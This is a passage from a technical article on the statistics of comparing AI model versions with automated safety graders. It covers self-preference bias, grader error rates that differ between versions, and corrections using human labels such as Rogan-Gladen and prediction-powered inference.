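*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as the judge. It can extend to related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated both biases with 90% confidence intervals. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses higher scores, two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B was significantly biased against itself. Claude and GPT judges also tended to score other models in their families higher. The self-bias was about as large as a 0.02 score difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could decide a close comparison between them.

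*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images and text and found self-preference in all of them, though GPT-4o's was relatively low. Among the models based on Qwen, nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with a different model showed a preference for the family. This is fairly weak evidence, because if each pairing were equally likely to go either way, nine or more of the 12 would favour the family about 7% of the time.

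Studies like these have to separate favouritism from quality, because a judge may score its own family higher for better work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple differences in scores can mix the two. Anthropic avoids this by keeping the text fixed and varying who it is attributed to. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, Anthropic describes giving the model transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output or unauthorised actions, and attributing the same transcript either to Claude or to another developer's model. Mythos 5.1 was 0.1 points more lenient on a ten-point scale when the prompt named Claude, and was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind.

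A bias of 0.1 is small, but the differences between versions are small too. If scores were spread evenly over the ten-point scale, a shift of 0.1 would move 1% of responses across a pass mark, which is more than the difference of 0.55 percentage points between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Most responses in a safety test are clearly acceptable, so the real effect on yes-or-no grades would probably be much smaller. If a grader gives more scores in the middle of its scale, the same bias can change the grades of more responses.

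Evaluators can remove this effect by not showing the grader labels that identify which model wrote each response. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a test of ten judges from nine developers, reports that such labels bias judges in both directions. Hiding the labels leaves the style of the responses unchanged, however. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to reduce self-preference by working on response style and post-training data, both of which related models tend to share.

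A grader can also favour models from its own family because it shares their mistakes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, analyse a judge that marks other models' answers against its own. If the judge answers 84% of questions correctly, it still gives an exact copy of itself 100%. A better model that gives the same answers except on 5% of questions, where it is right and the judge is wrong, gets only 95%, because the judge marks those correct answers as wrong. In a safety test, a grader and a version from the same family may both fail to recognise a request as dangerous, so the version answers it and the grader passes the answer.

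Dorner and colleagues point out that the ranking doesn't change if the grader's average error is the same for every model. This helps when one developer compares its own versions. Anthropic graded both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.6, so any general leniency towards Claude models cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It would not cancel in a comparison of Claude with GPT, or if A were the grading model itself and B a successor with a different style. High agreement with human labels does little to prevent a wrong ranking. If the grader agrees with human labels 99% of the time on each model, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their true rates differ by more than 2 percentage points.

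To check for family bias, the evaluator can grade the same responses with a second grader from another family, subtract one grader's paired difference from the other's on each prompt, and apply the Diebold-Mariano test to the results. A significant result shows that the two graders find different gaps between the versions. Family bias could cause this, but the graders may also make different kinds of mistakes, as the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation did on the two Llama models. In a *fully crossed* design, like the one in *Who Judges Matters*, judges from several families grade models from all of those families, but never their own responses. The evaluator can then adjust for each judge's overall strictness and each model's overall performance, and test whether judges are still more lenient within their own family.

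Fresh prompts don't remove self-preference, because the bias depends on the responses rather than the prompts. Switching to a grader from a different model family removes the grader's connection to the versions compared, but the new grader will have errors of its own.

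## Grading errors that differ between versions

An evaluator can use an error-prone grader to compare two versions, as long as its error rates are the same on both. If the rates differ, the grader's errors alone can make one version look more harmful, and adding prompts makes the wrong verdict more likely.

### From harm rates to flagged rates

Let $\pi_A$ be the share of A's responses that are harmful by the human labelling standard. The grader flags a share $s_A$ of those harmful responses, which is its sensitivity on A. It also flags a share $f_A$ of A's harmless responses, which is its *false-positive rate*, or one minus its specificity. A's expected flagged rate is therefore

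$$E[G^A] = s_A\,\pi_A + f_A\,(1-\pi_A),$$

and B's has the same form. Epidemiologists have studied this kind of error since the 1950s, because a diagnostic test that errs more often in one group of patients distorts comparisons between groups, as Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, points out.

If the grader has the same sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$ on both versions, subtracting one flagged rate from the other gives

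$$E[G^B - G^A] = (s - f)(\pi_B - \pi_A) = J \times \text{harm gap},$$

where $J$ is Youden's J. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 2% has a J of 0.88, so it turns a harm gap of 3 points into a grade gap of 2.6. A harm gap of zero gives a grade gap of zero. The ordinary test of equal grades is then also a valid test of equal harm, and as long as J is positive, the grade gap has the right sign.

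Grading errors reduce the test's power. Suppose A is harmful 5% of the time and B 8%, the flags are independent across versions, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of a significant result at the two-sided 5% level. She needs about 1,060 prompts with a perfect grader and 1,600 with the one above. Lee and colleagues illustrate their formulas with a grader that also has a sensitivity of 0.9 but flags 30% of harmless responses. Its J is 0.6, so the grade gap shrinks to 1.8 points. Because the gap is smaller and the many false alarms add noise, she would need about 10,900 prompts with that grader.

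Shared errors also loosen a non-inferiority margin. With a J of 0.6, a grade gap of 1 point corresponds to a harm gap of 1.7 points, so a version that passes a 1-point margin on grades may have a harm gap larger than 1 point.

### Different error rates

If both versions have the same harm rate $\pi$ but the grader's error rates differ, the grade gap is

$$\pi\,(s_B - s_A) + (1-\pi)(f_B - f_A).$$

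Suppose both versions are harmful 5% of the time and the grader's sensitivity is 0.9 on both. Its false-positive rate is 2% on A and 4% on B, perhaps because B explains its refusals at length and the grader mistakes some of the explanations for help. The grader flags 6.4% of A's responses and 8.3% of B's. The grade gap is 1.9 points and the harm gap is zero. With flags independent across versions, the Diebold-Mariano test behaves like this:

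| Prompts | Typical $z$ | Chance of rejecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1.2 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 2.3 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 3.6 | 95% |
| 20,000 | 7.3 | nearly 100% |

The tests correctly detect a difference in grades, but the versions do not differ in harm. Pairing normally helps, but here it makes the tests reject with fewer prompts. If both versions are harmful on the same 5% of prompts and the grader's errors are independent, the standard error is smaller and the typical $z$ at 5,000 prompts rises to 5.3.

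When harm is rare, false alarms affect the grade gap far more than missed harms do, because nearly all responses are harmless. In this example, a one-point change in the false-positive rate moves the gap by 0.95 points, while the same change in sensitivity moves it by 0.05. The grader's sensitivity on B would have to fall from 0.9 to 0.52 to cancel the extra false alarms on B.

Different error rates can also hide a regression. If the false-positive rate is 4% on A and 2% on B, and the harm rate rises from 5% to 7%, the flagged rate falls slightly, from 8.3% to 8.2%. With enough prompts, B would pass a strict non-inferiority test on grades even though its harm rate is 2 percentage points higher.

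A grader can be equally accurate on two equally harmful versions and still give them different scores. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems are each harmful half the time and the grader is right on 80% of the responses from each. The grader flags 46% of one system's responses and 60% of the other's. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. J, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, is 0.6 on both, so equal values of J don't guarantee a fair comparison either.

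The grader's error rates can differ between versions even if it treats each kind of response consistently. Suppose it catches 95% of dangerous instructions and 50% of fake news, whichever version wrote them. If 80% of A's harmful responses are dangerous instructions and the rest are fake news, its sensitivity on A is 0.86. If only 40% of B's are dangerous instructions and the rest are fake news, its sensitivity on B is 0.68. In this example, the evaluator can avoid the problem by testing each category separately, as in the Giacomini-White test with category indicators, because the error rates within a category are the same for both versions. Testing by category doesn't correct for differences in style within a category.

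### Imperfect outcomes in forecasting

Economists also score forecasts against imperfect records. Nobody observes a country's true output growth, and statistical agencies revise their estimates of it for years. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, worked out when the tests remain valid with such a *proxy* in place of the truth. They assume that the proxy is conditionally unbiased, meaning that its expected value, given what the forecasters knew beforehand, equals the true outcome's.

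Under squared error this is enough. If the proxy is the true outcome $y$ plus an error $u$, then for forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$

$$(y+u-x_1)^2 - (y+u-x_2)^2 = (y-x_1)^2 - (y-x_2)^2 - 2u\,(x_1-x_2).$$

The forecasters chose $x_1$ and $x_2$ before $u$ arose, and $u$ averages zero whatever they knew, so the last term averages zero. The same holds for every loss in the *Bregman class*,

$$L(y,x) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x),$$

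where $\phi$ is a strictly convex function. Squared error is the case $\phi(x)=x^2$. The only part that mixes the outcome with the forecast is linear in $y$, so an unbiased proxy leaves the expected loss differential unchanged. Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that, apart from terms that depend on the outcome alone, these are the only suitable losses with this property.

Absolute error is outside the class, and it can favor the worse forecast when a proxy replaces the truth. Suppose that true growth is always 2%, one forecaster always predicts 2% and the other always predicts 1%. The agency's proxy is 1% three quarters of the time and 5% otherwise, so it averages 2%. Measured against the proxy, the perfect forecast has an average absolute error of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 points, while the wrong forecast has 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1 point, so the wrong forecast looks better by half a point. Under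 squared error the averages are 3 and 4, so the perfect forecast is better by 1, the same margin as when both are measured against the truth.

Hoga and Dimitriadis simulated losses outside the class and found distorted false-alarm rates, with worse distortion in larger samples. Even for losses inside the class, a noisy proxy reduces power. When they compared professional forecasts of US growth made at different horizons, a more precise measure of growth gave clearer evidence that the later forecasts were better.

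This theory doesn't cover a grader's errors. Two forecasts of the same outcome share one measurement error, but each version's response has its own human label, so the grader makes a separate error (grade minus human label) on each. These errors cancel on average in the score difference only if their means are equal, and the errors depend on what each version writes. If a grader tends to flag refusals that mention bombs, anyone who knows that version B writes such refusals can predict the grader's errors on B.

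A yes-or-no grader that makes mistakes can't be unbiased on every response, because its error is 0 or −1 on a harmful response and 0 or +1 on a harmless one. False alarms and misses balance at only one harm rate, which is one in six for a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 2%. A grader that gives probabilities could have an average grade equal to the harm rate, whatever that rate is, if 30% of the responses it grades 0.3 are harmful, and likewise for every other grade. This has to hold for version A's responses and version B's separately, not just for the two sets combined.

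Hoga and Dimitriadis also describe a weaker condition from Li and Patton, which allows a biased proxy if the bias shrinks faster than the test's standard error. Measures of daily stock volatility can meet it because they improve as economists use more price observations per day. A frozen grader doesn't improve when the evaluator adds prompts, so the difference in its errors between the two versions stays the same while the standard error shrinks.

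### Audits of safety graders

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four graders on four open models' responses to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The researchers attacked the models in five ways. People scored 6,642 responses from 1 to 5 for compliance, and responses that scored 3 or more counted as harmful even if their instructions would not work.

To compare accuracy across models and attacks, the researchers took equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination, 2,746 in total. On requests without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In a balanced sample, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so J was −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. Changing the threshold did not fix the graders' poor accuracy, because they gave harmful and harmless responses similar scores.

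The researchers labelled only responses that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so these accuracies do not describe responses in general. The sample's harmless responses are all ones that StrongREJECT wrongly flagged, and the sample leaves out every harmful response that StrongREJECT missed. Suppose StrongREJECT wrongly flags 300 of 10,000 harmless responses, and a second grader wrongly flags 200, including 150 of those 300. The second grader's false-positive rate is 2% overall but 50% in a sample selected this way. The variation between models is still a warning that grading errors can differ between versions, but an evaluator can't put these error rates into the formula above.

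The percentages in the paper's description of its labels also appear to be swapped. The paper gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 5,205 is 78% of the 6,642 total. If the counts are right, fewer than a quarter of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful.

False alarms accumulate when an evaluator counts an attack as successful if the grader flags any of several responses. If a grader's false-positive rate is 2% for one version and 4% for the other, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 64% of the time for the first version and 87% for the second. The 2-point gap in false-positive rates therefore becomes a 23-point gap in measured attack success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples many responses looked like the strongest in one comparison but was the weakest once the researchers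 adjusted for false alarms.

Wan and colleagues labelled all 1,040 responses in their comparison of two Llama models, regardless of how the graders classified them, so their data give ordinary error rates. The eight graders each flagged between 1.9% and 7.7% of the responses. They all agreed on 928 responses, passing 918 and flagging 10, and disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful responses. The error rates below, calculated from Wan and colleagues' counts, explain why two of the graders ranked the models in opposite orders.

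| Grader and model | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier, Llama-2 | 17 of 22 (77%) | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 0.76 |
| HarmBench classifier, Llama-3 | 10 of 26 (38%) | 0 of 494 (0%) | 0.38 |
| OpenAI Moderation, Llama-2 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 11 of 498 (2.2%) | 0.30 |
| OpenAI Moderation, Llama-3 | 6 of 26 (23%) | 34 of 494 (6.9%) | 0.16 |

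The HarmBench classifier's sensitivity halved between the two models, and OpenAI Moderation's false-positive rate tripled. Of the eight graders, these were the two whose error rates differed most between the models, so an evaluator should expect smaller differences from a typical grader.

### Style, tone and policy

A new version may change how a model writes more than what it will help with. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether style alone affects graders. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, had a language model rewrite them in other styles, and had the new versions labelled again by hand. The human labels hardly changed, but rewriting the responses as stories changed the graders' error rates:

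| Grader | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

In a test where 5% of responses are harmful, false alarms would matter more than the missed harms that Eiras and colleagues emphasise. If A wrote plainly and B told stories, the HarmBench classifier's flagged rate would be 8.8 points lower for B than for A with no difference in harm, and 7.6 of those points would come from fewer false alarms. That estimate is rough, since the drop in the false alarm rate from 22% to 14% is only four responses. Bullet points had much smaller effects, so the size of the problem depends on the style.

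Apologies can also sway a grader. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models which of two responses was safer. When the responses were identical except for an apology at the start of one, GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the one with the apology. When the responses came from different models, adding an apology to one raised its win rate by 10 points or more with five of the judges, but lowered it by 8 points with Command R. Larger judges were not reliably more robust, and neither were judges that agreed more with people. These judges chose between two responses, so the results don't translate directly into error rates for grading one response at a time. But they suggest that a version that apologises and then complies could get better grades than it deserves.

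A change of policy can have a similar effect. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 LLM judges new context or a different definition of safety. The judges could use new information but seldom changed their verdicts when it conflicted with their priors. If a developer trains B to follow a revised policy and puts that policy in the grader's prompt, the grader may still apply its old standard and so make most of its mistakes on the responses that the revision was meant to change.

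Crayton measured how different error rates affect a comparison. Six models were asked about invented films, cities and scientists, and a grader marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. The models stayed the same while the follow-up prompt varied. The grader's overall F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of unsupported responses it catches, was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. Each of these rates rests on a few dozen responses, however, and a joint test did not reject equal rates (p = 0.11).

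The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases. A prompt expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims, compared with a neutral prompt, by 9.3 points according to the grader and 2.3 points according to the reference labels. The 7-point difference had a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels. The reference labels came from another language model, so the study shows that two automatic graders gave different estimates of an effect's size, but not which estimate was right.

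### Stronger graders

Several of these graders are old, and newer ones seem better in some respects. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a measure of bias towards long responses was below 0.011 for all 21 graders, far less than studies reported in 2023. But the graders' rankings moved by as many as 14 places between benchmarks, so a good result on one kind of material doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

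Some recent graders agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behaviour, the grader agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time. In a sample of 80 items in *Chain of Risk* (2026), graders and people gave a response the same severity score 86.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for pairs of people.

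These figures are encouraging about the quality of individual grades, but they are of little use for judging a comparison because they pool responses from different models and don't show whether errors were equally common on each. An evaluator would need about 1,140 labelled harmless responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false-positive rates of 2% and 4%. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) checked a larger sample in a study that compares the same model with and without a memory of earlier tasks. Its grader matched human judgments on about 91% of 855 cases, but this figure is also pooled, so false positives could still have been more common in one condition than in the other.

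Published error rates also need careful reading because their denominators can differ. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 responses (10 and 26 errors). The paper also reports that 94.4% of the grader's flags were correct, which implies about 195 harmful responses and 75 harmless ones. Under the usual definitions, which divide false positives by harmless responses and false negatives by harmful ones, both rates are about 13%.

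Strong graders are less accurate on ambiguous cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested recent models, including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on judging accuracy rather than safety. They were correct on about 97% of items overall but only 60% to 70% of ambiguous ones. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), six widely used models often gave contrasting verdicts on the same input, and the level of disagreement depended on the safety criterion. So if an update replaces clear refusals with partial answers, even a strong grader may make more mistakes on B than on A.

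### Successive versions and unrelated models

A grader's error rates can differ greatly between unrelated models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that one judge had a J of 0.18 on a Gemma model's answers to biology questions and 0.53 on a Qwen model's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two kinds of grader often marked a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models.

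Two versions of one model usually share much of their training and style, so large differences in grading error should be less common between them. Wan and colleagues' Llama models are a fairly demanding case because they are a generation apart. Subtracting the human harm gap from each grader's gap gives errors of −3.3 points for the HarmBench classifier and +3.5 for OpenAI Moderation. The other six graders' errors range from −1.7 points to zero. The study has too few grading mistakes to show clearly that any of these six errors differs from zero, or to rule out an error of one point. In a test with 5,000 prompts, flagged rates near 5% and independent flags, an error of one point would give a $z$ of about 2.3 by itself.

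A grader's errors can also depend on how capable each version is, even when both come from the same model family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each judge model's own answers as the key for marking other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family, and underrated more accurate ones. If version A is weaker than the grader and version B is stronger, these errors would make the improvement from A to B look smaller. The study used questions with known answers, so the effect on safety grades is uncertain.

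A small update limits how much the grading errors can differ, but it also limits the harm gap. Suppose an update changes 10% of responses. Among those, the harm rate rises from 5% to 10% and the false-positive rate from 2% to 8%, while sensitivity stays at 0.9. The harm gap is 0.5 points and the grade gap is about 1 point. If the update changed 1% of responses instead, both gaps would be a tenth as large, and the grade gap would still be about twice the harm gap.

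Grading errors seem most likely to differ between versions after an update to safety training, which often changes how a model refuses, apologises or gives partial help. Fable 5.1, for example, tends to decline a request and then offer related details. An update that only improves the model's coding would probably leave its refusals, and the grader's mistakes on them, much the same.

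## Correcting the test with human labels

If people label some of A's and B's responses, an evaluator can estimate how much of the grade gap comes from the grader's mistakes and remove that part. The Rogan-Gladen correction estimates the true rate of unsafe responses from the flagged rate, using estimates of the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the grader's average error on labelled responses and adjusts the average grade accordingly. PPI is usually the better choice for comparing two versions because it stays valid when the grader makes different mistakes on each.

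### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published their correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For safety grades, the evaluator first computes a version's flagged rate $\bar G$. People then label a sample of its responses, which gives estimates $\hat s$ of the grader's sensitivity and $\hat f$ of its false-positive rate. Solving the misclassification formula for the harm rate gives

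$$\hat\pi = \frac{\bar G - \hat f}{\hat s - \hat f}.$$

She does this for both versions and subtracts. In the earlier example, both versions are harmful 5% of the time, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 2% on A and 4% on B, so it flags 6.4% of A's responses and 8.3% of B's. With the exact error rates, the formula gives (0.064 − 0.02)/0.88 = 5% for A and (0.083 − 0.04)/0.86 = 5% for B, so the false gap of 1.9 points disappears.

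In practice the error rates are estimates. Lee and colleagues give the variance for one version as approximately

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left(\frac{p(1-p)}{P} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{n_1}\right),$$

where $p$ is the flagged rate and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of labelled responses that turn out to be harmless and harmful. Dividing by $J^2$ magnifies every source of error. It adds 29% to the variance when J is 0.88, but multiplies it by 25 when J is 0.2.

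Lee and colleagues also work out the best mix of labels. For version A it is about 6.5 harmless responses for each harmful one, compared with 19 in a random sample. The evaluator can't tell which responses are harmful before someone reads them, so she can only approximate this mix.

Another option is to convert a safety limit instead of the estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) turns a maximum failure rate $\alpha$ into a maximum flagged rate of $\hat f + (\hat s - \hat f)\alpha$. In the example, a 5% limit on the failure rate becomes a 6.4% limit on A's flagged rate and an 8.3% limit on B's.

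### Prediction-powered inference for paired differences

PPI, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator runs both versions on all her prompts and grades every response. She then picks $n$ of the prompts at random, and people label both responses to each. The other $P$ prompts have only grades. For a labelled prompt $j$, let

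$$W_j = H_j^B - H_j^A$$

be the difference between the two human labels. The corrected difference is

$$\hat\Delta_H = \frac1P\sum_{i=1}^P D_i + \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n (W_j - D_j).$$

The first term is the usual average paired difference. The second is the average labelled error, which is the human difference minus the grade difference. If the grader makes B look 2 points worse than it is, the second term is about −2 points.

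The two averages come from different prompts, so their variances add, and the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat\Delta_H}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_D^2/P + \hat\sigma_{W-D}^2/n}}.$$

This is a Diebold-Mariano statistic with an extra term in both the numerator and the denominator. It is approximately standard normal if the harm gap is zero and both samples are large. The evaluator can use the same standard error in a non-inferiority test. If prompts share templates, she should assign whole templates at random to the labelled or unlabelled group, and cluster both variances by template.

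PPI gives the grades full weight, so with a poor grader it can be less precise than the human labels alone. PPI++ adds a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\Delta_H(\lambda) = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n W_j + \lambda\left(\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^P D_i - \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n D_j\right).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives PPI, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the grader. The variance is smallest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(W, D)}{(1 + n/P)\,\sigma_D^2}, \qquad \text{where it equals} \qquad \frac{\sigma_W^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{P}{n+P}\right)$$

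and $\rho$ is the correlation between the human difference and the grade difference. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive this formula for paired data, along with a rule of thumb. When graded prompts far outnumber labelled ones, the grader reduces the number of labels needed by a share $\rho^2$. The evaluator has to estimate $\lambda^*$ from her labelled prompts, which adds a small bias that fades as $n$ grows.

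### Why the grader's training no longer matters

Fix any frozen grader $\hat\theta$, and let $\Delta_H$ be the harm gap. The labelled prompts are a random sample from the same pool as the others, so $D_j$ has the same expected value as $D_i$, the grade gap $\Delta(\hat\theta)$. Therefore

$$E[\hat\Delta_H \mid \hat\theta] = \Delta(\hat\theta) + \big(\Delta_H - \Delta(\hat\theta)\big) = \Delta_H.$$

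The grade gap cancels for any fixed $\lambda$, however large the gap is, because the two averages of $D$ inside the bracket have the same expected value. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove the corresponding result for a single rate.

The link to Escanciano and Parra's two conditions is not in their paper, but it is short. As a function of the grader's parameters, the expected corrected difference is constant:

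$$M(\theta) = E[D_i(\theta)] + E[W_j - D_j(\theta)] = \Delta_H \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The expected corrected difference is the same for every grader, so its derivative with respect to the grader is zero everywhere, including at the ideally trained grader. The score of the loss therefore has mean zero. The plain paired difference fails this condition. Squared error meets it, but its second-order term means that the trained grader must still converge at a fast rate. The corrected difference doesn't need a fast rate because its constant expectation has no second-order term. The argument also covers yes-or-no grades because it uses the average grade, not the derivative of a single grade.

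A badly trained grader therefore makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. For the earlier grader that flags every response longer than 200 words, PPI++ would set $\lambda$ near zero and rely on the human labels.

The proof depends on choosing at random which responses people label. If people label only the responses the grader flagged, they will find its false alarms but none of the harmful responses it missed.

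The correction also treats the human labels as correct. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of A's harmless responses as harmful and 3% of B's, the corrected difference will be about 1.9 points too high. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that such mistakes also distort the grader's estimated error rates, which then measure disagreement with the annotators rather than actual errors. Correcting for annotator mistakes is possible if the annotators' error rates are known and if, among responses with the same true label, their mistakes are unrelated to the grader's. A simpler precaution is to hide from annotators which version wrote each response.

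Finally, the normal approximation needs enough labels. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, simulated paired comparisons of web agents and found that nominal 95% intervals from PPI++ covered the true difference 89.8% of the time with 20 labelled tasks and 94.5% with 160. Those agents succeeded on 17% to 33% of tasks, so both success and failure were common. The approximation is less reliable when one outcome is rare. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), whose method adaptively chooses which items to label, reports severe undercoverage on a dataset of rare events.

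### A worked example

Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example has 5,000 graded prompts and 500 separately labelled ones, and that the two versions' responses are independent. The variance of the paired difference is

$$\sigma_D^2 = 0.064 \times 0.936 + 0.083 \times 0.917 \approx 0.136.$$

On A, the grader raises a false alarm on 1.9% of responses and misses a harmful one on 0.5%, so its error has a variance of 0.0238. On B, it raises a false alarm on 3.8% and misses 0.5%, for a variance of 0.0419. Adding the two gives $\sigma_{W-D}^2 \approx 0.0657$, and the standard error of the corrected difference is

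$$\sqrt{\frac{0.136}{5000} + \frac{0.0657}{500}} \approx 0.0126,$$

or 1.26 points. The 500 human labels alone would give $\sqrt{0.095/500}$, or 1.38 points.

| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grades alone | +1.9 points | 0.52 points |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 1.38 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates estimated for each version | about 0 | 1.44 points |
| PPI | 0 | 1.26 points |
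| PPI++ | about 0 | 0.99 points |

Suppose the average paired difference is exactly 1.9 points. Among the 500 labelled prompts, the grader has 10 false alarms and 2 misses on A, and 19 false alarms and 3 misses on B. It overcounts A's harmful responses by 8 and B's by 16, so the average labelled error is −8/500, or −1.6 points. The PPI estimate is 1.9 − 1.6 = 0.3 points, with a $z$ of about 0.2, compared with 3.6 before the correction.

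The 95% interval runs from about −2.2 to 2.8 points, so the evaluator still can't rule out that B is 2 points more harmful. Grading more prompts with the classifier would hardly help, because 83% of the variance comes from the 500 labelled ones. PPI++ lowers the standard error by giving the classifier's scores a weight of 0.55. She would need about 960 labelled prompts to match that standard error with human labels alone.

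### How many labels a grader can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on these savings. For a single model and yes-or-no grades, no unbiased method that treats the grader as a black box can make $n$ labels worth more than $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between grades and labels. They also showed that if the grader agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model gets its own task right, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so debiasing can save at most half of the labels.

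In a safety test, the model gets its task right when its response is safe, so a grader that passed every response would agree with people exactly as often as the model is right. The limit of one half therefore applies whenever the real grader agrees with people no more often than this one would.

In the worked example, the grader agrees with people on 97.6% of A's responses and 95.7% of B's, while 95% of the responses are safe. With unlimited graded prompts, PPI++ would save 53% of the human labels. The grader helps less when the model is safer. If only 1% of A's responses were harmful, the same grader would agree with people 97.9% of the time, while 99% of the responses were safe, and it could save at most 27% of the labels needed to estimate A's harm rate.

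High agreement between a grader and human labels doesn't guarantee any saving in the number of human labels needed. If a model is harmful 1% of the time and a grader flags a random 1% of its responses, the average grade is right and the grades match human labels 98% of the time, but they contain no information about which responses are harmful. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on exam questions and chat, the saving stayed below one half except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving somewhat.

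Savings tend to be smaller still for a difference between versions. If two versions fail on mostly the same prompts, subtraction removes much of what the grader is good at detecting, while its unrelated errors remain. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two versions' true outcomes and $r_\varepsilon$ the correlation between the grader's errors on them. Li shows that, for a grader with the same error rates on both versions, the proportional gain in effective labels is multiplied by

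$$\frac{1-r}{1-r_\varepsilon}.$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $r_\varepsilon = 0.2$, half of the gain remains. For the web agents, the grades made each label count as 1.64 labels for estimating one agent's success rate but only 1.30 for comparing two agents. In the same paper's tests of coding agents, the PPI++ intervals from 80 labelled tasks were just 5% narrower than intervals from the labels alone.

### Labels from one version or from both

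A developer that has already labelled A's responses may want to use the error rates estimated from those labels for B too. This is called *shared calibration*, while *version-specific calibration* requires labels on both versions' responses. With shared error rates, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the harm gap is the grade gap divided by J. In the worked example, using A's error rates for both versions gives 1.9/0.88, or about 2.2 points, which is further from the true gap of zero than the uncorrected 1.9 points.

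PPI++ can't avoid this problem. Suppose the evaluator starts from A's labelled harm rate and adjusts it by $\lambda$ times the difference in flagged rates. If the error rates really are the same on both versions, the expected result is

$$\pi_A + \lambda J(\pi_B - \pi_A),$$

which equals $\pi_B$ in general only if $\lambda = 1/J$. As Fiedler shows, this turns PPI++ into Rogan-Gladen. If the error rates differ, Li gives the error in the estimated gap as

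$$\frac{\pi_B\,(s_B - s_A) + (1-\pi_B)(f_B - f_A)}{J_A}.$$

Fiedler tested the methods on answers to exam questions by two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. The answer key gave the true result. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's were as follows, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

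| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
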